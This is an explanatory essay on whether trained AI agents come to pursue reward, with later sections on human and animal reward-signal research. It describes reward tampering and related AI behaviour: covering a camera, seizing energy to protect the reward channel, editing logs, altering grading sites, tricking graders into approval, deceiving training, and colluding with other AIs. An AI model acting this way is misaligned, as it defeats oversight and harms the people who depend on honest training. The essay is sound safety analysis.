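Byrnes's agent judges plans by values it has acquired from experience. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an idealised agent that observes its reward and treats it as information about its goal. They argue that no observation can show the agent that the reward stood for something other than itself. If people send a large reward to show that they are pleased with the state of the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them.

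In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to report how good the world is. A camera films the display, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards as equal to either the number on the box or the number the camera records.

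On every ordinary day, both hypotheses predict the same reward. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the data if the box is right ÷ probability of the data if the camera is right)

The fraction in brackets is 1, so more of the same experience never changes the odds. The agent can change them by holding a paper marked 1 in front of the lens. If the box displays 0.6 and the agent receives a reward of 1, this rules out the box hypothesis. The agent has then learned that it can raise its reward by tampering with O in the formula reward = R(O(S)).

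It may or may not be worthwhile to run this test. Suppose the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability p, expects to gain g per step by controlling what the camera sees, cares about the next H steps, and would lose c in reward by testing. Roughly, it should run the test if

p × g × H > c

With p = 0.01, g = 0.4 and H = 10,000, the expected gain is 40, so the agent should give up 3 to find out. If the agent counts only the next five steps, the expected gain is 0.02, so it should keep working.

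After the test, the agent tries to make the camera register a 1 for as long as possible. In a short version of the argument, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation), Cohen and Hutter point out that more energy can always reduce the risk of asteroids, cosmic rays or people damaging the camera. The agent would therefore compete with people for every usable joule on Earth. This conclusion depends on six assumptions, each of which faces a serious objection.

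1. *The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.* Cohen imagines an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each, and must work out how to score in every one. The main objection is Turner's, that an agent can earn reward without aiming at it. One critic describes a monk who correctly predicts that narcotics would feel better than meditation and still refuses them. Cohen answers that the game player must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and that it can interfere with whatever it observes. This is a good answer for visible scores, but it doesn't apply to a policy that never sees its reward.

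2. *The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.* Cohen has designed an agent that breaks this assumption. It keeps several plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the most pessimistic of them, so it tends to avoid anything new, including the test with the paper. Cohen thinks that normal progress in reinforcement learning won't produce such an agent unless someone sets out to build one.

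3. *The agent isn't strongly biased towards the box hypothesis from the start.* A chess program probably is. The idea that reward comes from winning is far simpler than the idea that there is a planet with a computer on it that records wins. Cohen expects this advantage to shrink for agents that have to understand cameras and computers anyway. One interviewer suggested covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent could adjust its hypothesis to "what the camera sees, unless someone says it doesn't count", though enough complications of this sort might make the camera hypothesis too unwieldy to consider.

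4. *Testing is cheap.* It isn't cheap for an agent that cares only about the near future, because a test uses up much of the time it cares about. Cohen regards such short-sightedness as a promising safeguard, but warns that an agent interested only in the next hour might find a way to stop the clock that ends the hour.

5. *The agent has some way to take control of its reward and keep it.* Cohen's own counterexample is a sealed room containing the AI's screen and the person who rewards it. The AI can only display text, and its episode ends before the door opens. The AI might still manipulate the person to get reward, but it would have no reason to care what they did after leaving. The cost is that the AI can help the rest of the world only through what this person understands and passes on.

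6. *A sufficiently advanced agent will beat weaker opponents if winning is possible.* One interviewer observed that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and asked whether other AI systems might keep the agent in check. Cohen doubts it. Those systems would also want control of their rewards, so the agent could offer to secure everyone's reward in return for being left alone.

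Cohen and Byrnes differ most clearly on the assumption about bias. In the candy calculation, a concept that arrives late and predicts nothing new stays at zero, so the learner has no desire that would lead it to run the test. For Cohen's planner, a late hypothesis that fits the evidence keeps its initial probability, and a small probability can justify a test if the agent plans far enough ahead. However, Byrnes's suggestion about simple sensory cues supports Cohen's view, since the number in the camera image is closer to the agent's senses than the number on the box.

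They also differ on what the agent is trying to get. An adult can be certain that candy works through a brain signal and still want only the candy. Cohen's planner can't separate belief from desire, because its goal is whatever it believes reward to be. Showing a system its reward gives it the evidence it needs for the test but doesn't determine which of the two kinds of agent it is.

Engineers might be able to choose how an agent judges outcomes. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) proposes current-RF optimisation, a principle under which the agent judges future outcomes by the reward function it has now. Such an agent gains nothing by rewriting the function, because it would still judge the result by the present version. The principle doesn't stop the agent from tampering with the function's inputs, for example by holding a piece of paper in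 front of the camera.

Cohen's argument does not apply to systems that only imitate people. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. A language model that has only been pretrained imitates text and has no reward to observe. If its developers then train it to earn high scores on long tasks and show it those scores as it works, it is more like the agent in front of the magic box.

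## The view that selection for reward matters more than seeing it

Developers can train a language model without showing it a score, but the scores still shape its behaviour. In the online discussion with Ngo, Paul Christiano argues that selection for reward matters more than whether the model sees the score. If training has produced a policy that earns high reward in a very wide range of situations, he expects it to earn high reward in new situations too. This prediction about behaviour could hold even for a policy that never thinks about reward. But thinking about the grader is often a good way to score well, and Christiano expects capable models to understand what reward is while they are still in training.

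### Where the grader and the task come apart

Christiano describes a causal chain in which the policy does the task, people think it did, it gets a high reward, and training reinforces what it did. If these events always happened together, training could not favour a policy that aimed at one of them over one that aimed at another. But graders make mistakes, so Christiano expects the training data to contain many cases where one event happens without another.

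Suppose the trash-collecting robot trains for 1,000 episodes. In each one, it has one wrapper to put away, and the supervisor can press the button once. In 950 episodes, the can stands in its usual corner, and the supervisor presses the button when the wrapper lands in the can. In the other 50, someone has moved the can and left a laundry basket in the corner. Through the ceiling camera, the basket looks like the can, so the supervisor presses the button when the wrapper lands in the basket and does nothing when it lands in the can.

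| What the robot does | Presses in 950 ordinary episodes | Presses in 50 mistaken episodes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims to put trash in the can | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Aims at whatever the supervisor will approve | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Drops wrappers into whatever stands in the corner | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The robot that aims at the task loses 50 presses, so training tends to replace it with one that scores better. This advantage depends on the kind of mistake the supervisor makes. If the supervisor never errs and presses only for the can, the first two robots both score 1,000, so selection favours neither, while the robot with the corner habit scores 950. If the supervisor's finger sometimes slips at random, no policy can anticipate it, and aiming at approval earns no more than doing the task. If the supervisor is too generous and presses for both the can and the basket, the first robot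 loses no presses. It would fall behind only if the can were sometimes too hard to reach and the basket were easier. The selection argument therefore applies only when a policy can predict the supervisor's mistakes and those mistakes make doing the task score worse than something else.

The robot in the last row is a harder problem for the argument because it earns every press without representing the supervisor at all. Christiano concedes something close to this. He says that a policy that really optimises reward may not do much better than a collection of habits, so we can't strongly predict which one training will find. He thinks this is a reason not to be certain that models will pursue reward, but that it is compatible with a probability of about 50%.

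The corner habit works only because all 50 mistakes are alike. If the supervisor made 50 different mistakes, for example one because of glare on the lens and another because of a misread instruction, the robot would need a separate habit for each and would have only one episode to learn it. A robot that considered what the supervisor could see and what the supervisor had been told to reward might handle most of them.

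### How much the starting point matters

*Physics of RL* treated reward-seeking as a habit whose share of a system's attempts grows or shrinks. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly predicts that training will favour a pattern of thought to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected. The model also gives each pattern a prior, which is roughly how readily the network would learn it anyway. A "motivation" here is only a way of predicting what the system does, and could be as simple as wanting every opening bracket in a program to have a closing one.

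In an idealised version, each round of training multiplies a pattern's share by its score. The odds of a policy that aims at approval, relative to one that aims at the task, are then

odds after n rounds = starting odds × (1,000 / 950)ⁿ

If the starting odds are 1 to 1,000, the two policies become equally common after about 135 rounds. If the robot that aims at the task also has habits that capture 40 of the 50 mistaken presses, its score is 990, and the other policy needs about 688 rounds to become equally common. If the habits capture all 50, the odds stay at 1 to 1,000.

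Neural networks don't update this neatly, but the calculation helps show where Christiano and Ngo disagree. Christiano emphasises the difference in scores, while Ngo emphasises the starting odds and the time available. Ngo's reason is that early in training many simpler changes would also improve a policy's score, and the network may learn those first.

Selection also can't act on a motivation that never arises. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes this point, because exploration determines which motivations the reward function evaluates. This may not protect language models much, since OpenAI observed elaborate reasoning about tests and training in some scenarios by the end of capabilities-focused reinforcement learning.

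### Why better grading might not be enough

*Without specific countermeasures* (Cotra, 2022) imagines a company called Magma that trains a powerful model, Alex, with human feedback on many kinds of task at once, including software development, novel-writing and games. Cotra expects Alex to "play the training game", working out what will earn the most reward and doing that. If Alex had started with a benevolent goal and always acted on it openly, it would have lost reward whenever its graders preferred something else. Training would therefore have pushed it either to drop the goal or to stop acting on it openly.

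Magma could hire better graders. In Cold Takes' *Appendices*, published alongside the essay, Cotra considers a scheme in which Alex talks to third-graders while sixth-graders judge its honesty, then talks to sixth-graders while ninth-graders judge, and so on. Magma hopes that Alex will learn to always be honest, in case someone better informed is judging. Cotra thinks Alex would realise that Magma would eventually run out of better-informed people, and would behave as if the best available judges were always watching. Those judges have blind spots too. For example, if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s with the most brilliant scholars of the time as graders, complete honesty still wouldn't have earned the most reward.

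Better grading would still slow the process. If a second camera reduced the supervisor's mistakes from 50 to 5, the policy that aims at approval would need about 1,379 rounds to catch up instead of 135, and training might end before then.

Magma could also vary the tasks and the graders in the hope that different people's mistakes would cancel out. Variety helps in simpler cases. Cotra cites an agent that learned to collect a gem in a maze where the gem was always yellow, and that later preferred yellow objects to gems of other colours. Training it with gems of many colours would probably have taught it to collect gems. Cotra accepts that a varied set of graders might make Alex behave honestly more often, because it would be less sure what any one of them wanted. But Alex would still know that people were training it. Variety would also weaken the corner habit, as it would the yellow-gem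 habit, because Alex would meet more situations that its habits didn't cover and would do better in them by asking how to get the most reward.

Cotra suggests that besides misleading its graders, Alex might find security holes in the system that handles their scores. It could edit the log of its actions before anyone reviewed it, replacing a wrong prediction with a right one. It could send contractors what looked like routine instructions to click "thumbs up" as an attention check, or change the grading website so that a click on "thumbs down" recorded the opposite. It could offer an employee ideas that would help them get promoted in return for altering its rewards.

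In the formula reward = R(O(S)), the edited log changes O and the altered website changes R. Cotra finds these actions more speculative than ordinary manipulation. Such opportunities may be rare, flattery is often easier, and Magma would probably respond to a discovered break-in with a large penalty or major retraining. However, one successful attempt would immediately strengthen whatever inclination led to it, and a later penalty might not undo the change. Turner's advice to keep the button away from an inexperienced robot reflects the same worry about accidental success, and in neither case does the system need to see its score.

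Cotra also describes evidence that would change her mind. Researchers would show that a pretrained model can recognise the colour red, then reward it for approaching red objects. They would correctly predict in advance that it would approach purple ones instead, because purple is a more natural goal for training to produce. Cotra would want many successes of this kind in different domains. In her view, anyone who expects a powerful model not to play the training game is claiming to know a specific way in which training consistently falls short of the best-scoring policy. This puts most of the burden of proof on her critics. Turner would not accept that burden, because he doesn't think pursuing reward is the default.

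### What else selection carries along

Turner replies that selecting for reward selects equally for everything that goes with reward. In the 950 ordinary episodes, the robots that score well also tidy the room, travel to the corner and open their grippers over the can. We can't tell from their high scores which of these things they aim at. Turner accepts that training selects for reward but considers this a weak claim, and would rather ask which stand-ins for reward a network is likely to learn.

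Geneticists call a similar effect hitchhiking, when a gene with no benefit of its own spreads because it sits next to a useful one. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies it in language models with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In a toy version where each possible answer has a fixed amount of some trait, the equation reduces to

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s)

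Here s is the amount of the trait in an answer, and ω is the factor by which an update makes that answer more or less common. Suppose 10% of a model's answers contain a joke. Jokes don't affect the score, but they tend to appear in better answers, and one update makes answers with jokes 1.2 times as common. The covariance is 0.1 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.02, so jokes rise from 10% of answers to 12%.

The toy experiment keeps each answer's chance of reward fixed and varies how the trait is spread across the answers. Reward improves the same way in every version, while the trait's frequency changes differently. This supports Turner, since we can't tell from rising scores alone what else is spreading. But hitchhiking lasts only while the trait keeps appearing in high-scoring answers. In the 50 mistaken episodes, putting trash in the can earns nothing, so selection there works against the habit that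 Turner expects to become the robot's goal.

*Models Don't "Get Reward"* also starts from selection and reaches a conclusion closer to Turner's. It compares training to breeding dogs that sit on command by keeping only the dogs that sat, without ever giving a dog a biscuit. A dog bred this way need not want biscuits. Likewise, if training makes a model pursue a goal, that is because pursuing the goal scored well, and the goal need not be reward. Christiano could agree about this dog, since it doesn't know what the breeder is selecting for. He would expect a different result from a dog that did know, particularly if the breeder were easy to fool.

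The same difference appears in the argument about evolution. Christiano objected to Ngo's comparison between reward and genes because people evolved without understanding genes, whereas models will understand reward during training. He suggested a closer comparison, between wanting to have children and wanting to leave a legacy after death. People want both, although they never observe their own legacy.

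Christiano doubts that reinforcement alone explains human values, partly because evolution selected people for pursuing things in the outside world. Turner doubts that evolution needed to do this. He imagines an ancestor who cared only about the good feelings that come from eating bread, having sex or watching a child's birth. The best way to get those feelings was usually to do those things, so this ancestor might have left as many descendants as anyone else.

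Another participant asked whether such a parent would die for their children when doing so would help their genes survive. Turner thought they probably would not, though a learned desire for status might lead them to, and conceded that this was slight evidence for Christiano's side. In self-sacrifice the feeling and the outcome diverge, as approval and tidiness do in the laundry basket example. How strongly evolution favoured people who cared about the outcome depends on how often their ancestors faced such cases.

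### Reward as a final goal and as a means

A robot might also work for approval because it wants to avoid retraining, or because it plans to do something else once nobody is watching. It would collect the same 1,000 presses as a robot that wanted approval for its own sake, so selection on behaviour wouldn't favour one over the other. Cotra similarly argues that Alex could have had many goals other than its hidden benevolent one and still behaved the same way in the lab.

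Ngo thinks a policy is likely to pursue reward as a means before it pursues reward as an end. Final goals tend to be stable, whereas an agent can change its strategy as soon as it learns something new. A policy that already has goals when it comes to understand reward can therefore adopt reward more easily as a means. Ngo compares this with people who, if they could one day make thousands of clones of themselves, would be more likely to do so for some other purpose than out of devotion to their genes. Ngo allows that a policy might pursue reward as a means at first and gradually come to want it for its own sake.

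Ngo's doubts about reward as a long-term goal, rather than a goal within one episode, raise the question of whether a deployed model with the long-term goal would spend its effort trying to get its conversations into the training data. Christiano replies that training would remove such behaviour. If an agent misbehaves because it believes that developers will train on an episode only if it does, the misbehaviour gets a low score and the update weakens it. The agent that remains acts to earn the most reward on the assumption that the episode will be used for training.

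This answer works best for deployments that resemble training. One participant asked what reward would mean to an AI that had copied itself to another server just before the original lab blew up. Christiano accepted that the idea becomes ambiguous in such cases, but not in a typical deployment, where developers could have sampled the episode for training. The ambiguity doesn't necessarily make the system safer. Ngo imagined a policy that rewrites its training algorithm to count only one step, scores perfectly on that step and then stops. Christiano pointed out that the policy would still have seized control of the training system, even if it had no interest in keeping control.

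Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward as only one of several such goals. One kind of system seeks reward over the whole episode, while another seeks the return that training assigns to an individual action. Ruling out one kind does not rule out the other, and Redwood Research sees no reason to regard reward-seekers as privileged among these systems.

### How a simple training rule can produce a planner

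Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, thinks a simple training rule can produce a policy that plans for reward, even when the training method has no world model. He therefore thinks that limiting *Reward is not the optimization target* to such methods protects its argument less than it seems to.

Branwen's example has two levers, one of which usually gives a reward. A simple network that receives no input learns to pull the left lever. If someone swaps the levers after training ends, the network keeps pulling the left one because it learned an action, not a goal. Engineers could instead use the same rule to train a recurrent network, which has a memory, while showing it its past rewards and occasionally swapping the levers. If the levers are swapped after training ends, this network pulls the wrong one a few times and then switches, although its parameters no longer change.

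In effect, the network has learned to weigh evidence. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the odds that someone has just swapped them are 1 to 1,000. Each failure is four times as likely after a swap as before one. Four failures in a row raise the odds of a swap to 256 to 1,000, and a fifth raises them to 1,024 to 1,000. An optimal network would therefore switch after the fifth failure. The training rule favours a network that behaves as if it had concepts of levers and swaps, even though the rule itself contains neither concept.

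The network with a memory can see its past rewards, so this version equally supports the view that agents come to want what they can see. Branwen also describes a variation in which an input shows which lever currently gives a reward. The network would learn to use this cue and switch levers without a single failure. It would need information about what will be rewarded, but would not need to see the reward itself. A language model that has read about its grader may be in a similar position.

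Training can also turn planning back into habit. Planning uses a lot of computation, and if the levers follow a fixed pattern, a one-line rule can get the same result with much less. Branwen's argument therefore suggests that planning for reward will persist mainly where the way to get reward keeps changing, which is also where Cotra expects it.

A commenter on Turner's essay describes how selection might overcome an agent's wish to preserve its values. A reflective agent could ask itself whether trying to increase its reward would be good or bad, and answer "bad". If a small change to the network would make it answer "good" and earn more reward, training could push the network toward that change. With the methods Turner has in mind, though, the agent would have to answer "good" and act on it at least occasionally before an update could strengthen that answer.

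### Measuring the pressure

Most of these arguments have relied on thought experiments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The team, which also includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested the framework on several training pipelines and models. They want to give people who disagree about such pressures a shared way to test their claims.

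The trait to measure in this dispute would be reasoning about the grader. Suppose the share of attempts that involve such reasoning rises from 10% to 12% during part of the robot's training. If nearly all of the increase comes from the 50 episodes in which the supervisor is mistaken, that supports Christiano's account. If it comes equally from the 950 ordinary episodes, the increase has another cause. The reasoning might make the robot more careful in general, or it might be reinforced only because it occurs alongside a useful skill.

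Engineers could then correct the supervisor's mistakes and repeat the run. If Christiano's account is right, most of the increase should disappear, whereas hitchhiking on a useful skill should continue much as before. Neither result would show whether the robot wanted approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, since both motives involve the same reasoning about the supervisor.

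## How far people can perceive and influence their own reward signals

The comparison between people and AI systems depends on the claim that people can neither perceive nor alter the signals that train their brains. Psychologists and neuroscientists have tested parts of this claim. People seem unable to perceive these signals accurately, but they can influence them somewhat, even without electrodes or drugs.

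### What the brain has to work out

A program that learns to play Ms. Pac-Man receives each change in its score as a number, through a channel separate from the picture of the maze. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield point out that a person playing the same game has no such channel. The person sees the score on the screen along with everything else, and their brain has to work out what it is worth. The taste of an apple and the warmth of a hug also arrive as sensations, and Juechems and Summerfield argue that the brain has to infer their value too. Some researchers have instead called dopamine neurons a "reward retina", as if these neurons sensed reward in the outside world.

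How rewarding something is depends on the person's state. A hamburger may be worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, or to a committed vegetarian. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that the brain compares a person's current state with a desired one and treats any reduction in the distance between them as reward. Suppose someone is three units short of food and four units short of water. The distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A glass of water that supplies one unit reduces it to √(3² + 3²), or about 4.24, so the reward is about 0.76. If the person were only one unit short of water, the same glass would give a reward of about 0.16.

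This means people can change how rewarding something is, for example by going for a long run before having a drink, but they gain nothing overall. If the run takes them from one unit short of water to four, the distance grows from 3.16 to 5, a loss of 1.84. Drinking three glasses of water then brings the distance back to 3.16, a gain of 1.84.

Juechems and Summerfield extend the idea to goals that people acquire, such as financial stability or professional status. Someone who takes up chess can find winning rewarding, but can also fall short of that new goal. If the theory is right, people change their own reward functions all the time, though slowly and with little benefit.

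### Learning from cues that people don't notice

In *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008) tested whether reward could shape people's choices without their noticing what they had learned. They showed 20 people abstract symbols for 33 or 50 milliseconds, with a scrambled image before and after each one to hide it. After each symbol, the participant chose between a safe response and a risky one. The risky response won £1 after one symbol, lost £1 after another and had no effect after a third.

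When asked, participants couldn't tell the hidden symbols apart. Yet by the end they chose correctly 63% of the time and had won £7.50 on average, whereas guessing would have earned them nothing. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that receives dopamine from the midbrain, also followed the values and prediction errors from a standard learning model.

Later attempts to find this effect have mostly failed. *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans* (Skora, Yeomans and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments. The first used a more sensitive version of the task. The second hid the symbols in a different way, which let symbol, action and outcome overlap in time, and replaced the money with a more basic kind of reward. Participants didn't learn in either experiment. The team had also run a registered replication, *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental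 conditioning*, which FORRT's replication record lists as a failure.

*Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding* (Skora, Scott and Jocham, 2024) compared visible and hidden symbols in the same people. The researchers measured learning with d′, which is zero if someone responds to the winning and losing symbols alike. Among the 25 people in the analysis, d′ averaged 2.90 for visible symbols and 0.03 for hidden ones. The result for hidden symbols was about 17 times more likely if there was no learning than if there was learning of the size the researchers expected. Participants who had learned with visible symbols couldn't use that knowledge once the symbols were hidden. *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception* (Höhmann, Jocham and Skora) reached the same conclusion about well-practised habits in 75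 people.

Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, did find learning from hidden symbols, but only when participants attended to the place where the symbol appeared. The failures to find such learning are more convincing, because Skora and colleagues designed their tests to distinguish evidence of no learning from an inconclusive result. But a barely visible symbol is also a weak stimulus, so the failures may partly reflect how little information reached the brain.

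All these experiments hid the cue but let participants see whether they had won, so the results don't show whether people can learn from a reward they never notice. One older experiment comes closer to testing this. According to the review *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, former opioid addicts pressed a lever for morphine doses so small that they reported feeling nothing. The review cautions that they were given instructions and might not have learned the task from an unfelt reward alone.

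If people do need to notice a cue to learn from it, credit for reward will mostly go to things they can perceive, such as food and faces. This fits the view of Ngo and Byrnes that agents come to want what they can see. It would also help explain why few people want the reward signal in the brain itself.

### Why a good mood is not a readout

People can at least feel pleased or disappointed, and these feelings partly follow prediction errors. In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) had 26 people choose between safe amounts of money and gambles, and asked them every few choices how happy they were at that moment. The participants' reported happiness depended less on their total winnings than on how recent outcomes compared with their expectations. The team found the same pattern in 18,420 people who played a version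 of the game on their phones.

Their model is roughly

happiness = baseline + w₁C + w₂E + w₃P

where C, E and P are running totals of safe rewards, the expected values of chosen gambles, and prediction errors. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ say how much each total matters. Older events count for less in each total. If their influence halves with every choice, a prediction error of +4 from two choices ago adds as much happiness as an error of +1 from the latest choice. A person who feels pleased can't tell from the feeling which of these happened, or whether they are pleased because of a safe reward instead.

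The trash-collecting robot would be in a similar position if its lamp showed a blurred average of recent button presses and also brightened whenever the sun came out. It could learn something about its reward from the lamp, but it couldn't recover the number the training computer used for any particular action. In people, scientists also haven't settled which brain signal, if any, corresponds to that number.

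Mood can also follow a false belief about brain activity. *Subjective regulation success mediates the influence of neurofeedback performance on mood* reports experiments in which people tried to control activity in parts of the brain, including the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. Their mood improved when they thought they were succeeding, even for regions where they were not. Activity in these regions isn't the brain's reward signal, but the result suggests that a pleasant feeling is not a reliable measure of brain activity.

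### Raising midbrain activity by thought

Neurofeedback gives people a measurement they normally lack. A person lies in a brain scanner and watches a display that rises and falls with activity in a chosen brain region. Smithsonian Magazine quotes Nitzan Lubianiker, who uses the method, calling it "a sort of window into an unconscious neural activity." The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which indicate neural activity indirectly, so it doesn't show how much dopamine the neurons release.

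In *Neurofeedback-mediated self-regulation of the dopaminergic midbrain*, Sulzer, Sitaram and colleagues (2013) asked people to imagine rewarding scenes while watching a display of activity in the midbrain areas that contain most of the brain's dopamine neurons. According to NIDA's *Voluntary Control of Brain Reward Circuitry*, participants tried to raise a ball on the screen, and romantic or sexual scenes worked best. Fifteen people received true feedback, while another 17 saw the ball fall when activity rose. Both groups could raise midbrain activity by imagination before receiving any feedback, but only true feedback improved this ability.

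MacInnes, Dickerson and colleagues found in *Cognitive Neurostimulation* (2016) that people without training could not reliably activate the ventral tegmental area, one of these midbrain areas, by trying to motivate themselves. After training with feedback on a display, they could do it with the display switched off. A participant in research at the same laboratory wrote in *Training the Brain's Motivation Center* (Scientific American) about imagining winning a race before thousands of cheering spectators and seeing the feedback bar on the screen jump. But Duke Today (2016) reported that the team had not yet tested whether the training changed participants' behaviour.

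Other experiments have not found such a lasting gain. Hellrung, Kirschner and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of individual differences in neurofeedback training illuminates successful self-regulation*, combined the data from Sulzer's experiment with data from 28 other healthy people. For each person, they calculated

gain = (imagining − resting, after training) − (imagining − resting, before training)

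using midbrain activity measured without feedback. The average gain was 0.01 and −0.02 in the two groups that had received true feedback and −0.05 in the group with inverted feedback. These averages did not differ significantly, and all were close to zero. Individuals varied a lot, though, and those who improved most during training with true feedback tended to keep more of the improvement. Hellrung and colleagues suggest that differences in the instructions may partly explain why MacInnes and colleagues found an average gain. The tests came straight after training, so even the successes say little about how long the skill lasts.

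Recent work has not changed this conclusion much. Gu, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time fMRI Neurofeedback Modulation of Dopaminergic Midbrain Activity in Young Adults*, trained people at risk of gaming addiction to reduce their midbrain activity after seeing gaming images. Only ten people received real feedback, and the evidence that they could still reduce the activity without it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The 2025 trial protocol *Co-Boost* recommends repeated sessions for cocaine users, because an earlier experiment found no lasting ability to control midbrain activity after a single session.

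In a larger trial, Lubianiker and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people neurofeedback and asked them to raise activity in different brain regions using mental strategies of their choice. Another 17 people received no neurofeedback. EMJ's *Brains Reward Circuitry Boosts Immune Function* reports that activity in the reward system rose both in people who received feedback from it and in those who received feedback from other regions. Watching a readout of the reward system may therefore matter less for raising its activity than pleasant thoughts or the satisfaction of doing well. Participants with more activity in the ventral tegmental area also had a stronger antibody response to a vaccine, but the correlation was modest (r = 0.31), and Nature Asia reports that antibody levels did not differ significantly between the groups.

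*Reinforcement learning links spontaneous cortical dopamine impulses to reward* (Foo, Lozada et al., 2021) showed that mice can learn something similar. The researchers implanted fluorescent, dopamine-sensitive cells in a part of the cortex that processes touch. Dopamine there rose spontaneously about once every two minutes. The researchers then released a drop of sugar water whenever dopamine passed a threshold. They raised the threshold slightly after each success, so the mice had to keep producing more dopamine to earn sugar at the same rate.

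By the second daily session, the nine mice in training had a higher background level of dopamine. Their dopamine bursts came about once a minute and lasted 43 seconds on average, compared with 12 seconds in untrained mice. Before training, a burst typically began 11 seconds after a mouse started licking the spout, but by the second session it began about 5 seconds before the licking started. Three other mice that received sugar at random times showed no such increase.

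The mice didn't need to perceive their dopamine to do this. Credit assignment could strengthen whatever brain activity tended to come before the sugar. So an animal can gain some control over a reward-related signal without being able to observe it.

The increase in dopamine disappeared on the day Foo and colleagues withheld the sugar. In the three mice they tested further, it returned when they gave the sugar again and disappeared when they stopped. If producing the extra dopamine had been a strong reward in itself, the mice should have kept doing it. This evidence is limited because dopamine in the touch cortex may have a different function from dopamine in the ventral striatum. But human neurofeedback also relies on an outside reward. Hellrung and colleagues treat the rising display as a small reward that strengthens whichever mental strategy came before it.

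### Why imagining dinner doesn't replace eating it

Juechems and Summerfield's theory would explain why people don't spend much more time imagining rewards, even if doing so can activate the midbrain. In their theory, reward comes from getting closer to a desired state. Imagining a glass of water leaves a thirsty person just as short of water as before, so it produces no reward.

Prediction errors suggest another reason. In the standard equation that de Font-Reaulx uses, the error is

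δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward, V(s) is the value of the situation a person was in, and V(s′) is the value of the one they are in now. Suppose a hungry person starts to imagine a pizza, and the brain treats this as a move from a situation worth 0 to one worth 5. The error is +5, which might feel like a small thrill. When the daydream ends with no pizza, they return to a situation worth 0 and the error is −5. The two cancel. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value of the daydream also drops from 5 to 4, then to 3.2 the next time, so it soon loses its appeal.

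But the brain can't treat imagined situations exactly like real ones. If it did, people who often planned their dinner would gradually lose interest in dinner, so it must have some way of discounting what it imagines. This would make sense under De Font-Reaulx's theory that reward signals are evidence about value. A signal that someone produces deliberately is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and they can disregard it once they know where it came from.

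The comparison with illusions also shows a weakness in this explanation, because two lines of equal length can still look unequal after someone has measured them. Likewise, knowing the source of a reward signal might change a person's considered judgement without stopping the signal from training their habits. De Font-Reaulx accepts that simple reward learning goes wrong when its signals are systematically misleading, as when sweetness rewards unhealthy eating in someone who aims to eat healthily. A daydream may be easy to resist mainly because its signal is weak and brief.

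### Which parts of the premise survive

The claim that human reward signals are hidden and fixed is too simple. How much of it is true depends on the kind of access:

| Kind of access | What people can do without devices or drugs | Does the premise hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the signal while acting | Feel moods and pleasures that partly follow it | Mostly |
| Knowing how it is computed | Learn what they enjoy, and read incomplete scientific theories | Partly |
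| Inferring it from consequences | Notice how their habits and tastes have changed | No |
| Giving the reward function false inputs | Imagine rewarding scenes, with modest and unreliable effects on the midbrain | Partly |
| Changing the reward function | Alter their needs and take up new goals, usually slowly | Partly |
| Setting the signal directly | Nothing that these experiments have found | Yes |

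Neurofeedback counts as a false input because participants influence their midbrain indirectly. They imagine a scene, and the brain responds much as it might to a real one.

These results support one of the argument's two explanations, the lack of strong control, better than the other, the lack of a clear readout. People can want more reward without a clear readout, since anyone can read about dopamine and decide they want more of it. But someone who wanted a large and lasting reward signal, and had only their imagination to produce it, would get very little. Most people don't spend their days imagining rewards, but this is therefore poor evidence that they would refuse a method that worked.

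## What people and animals do when they can trigger reward directly

Electrodes and drugs can affect the brain's reward system far more strongly than imagination can, and some people and many laboratory animals have had access to them. Their behaviour is a natural test of the two explanations for human restraint. If people leave the reward signal alone because they can't reach it, those who can reach it should begin to pursue it. If people leave it alone because of what they already care about, many of those with access should refuse to use it or stop after trying it.

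People differ in how much access they have to direct reward. Nearly every adult knows that heroin exists, far fewer have tried it, and even fewer always have a supply at hand. According to Byrnes's blocking account, a desire grows only when an unexpected reward arrives, so the behavior of people who only know about heroin is little evidence of what they would do after a dose. The argument from preserving one's values predicts that many people would refrain from using it in all of these situations if they could foresee what it would do to them.

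### Rats with a lever and an electrode

James Olds and Peter Milner published the classic experiment in 1954. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes how a rat spent three hours in a box where pressing a lever sent a brief current through an electrode in its brain, followed by 30 minutes when the lever did nothing. Olds and Milner compared how much time the rat spent pressing in each period. With the electrode in some places, rats pressed far more when the current was on, and this effect was extreme in the septal area, a region near the hypothalamus. In other places the current made no difference, or the rats did everything they could to avoid it.

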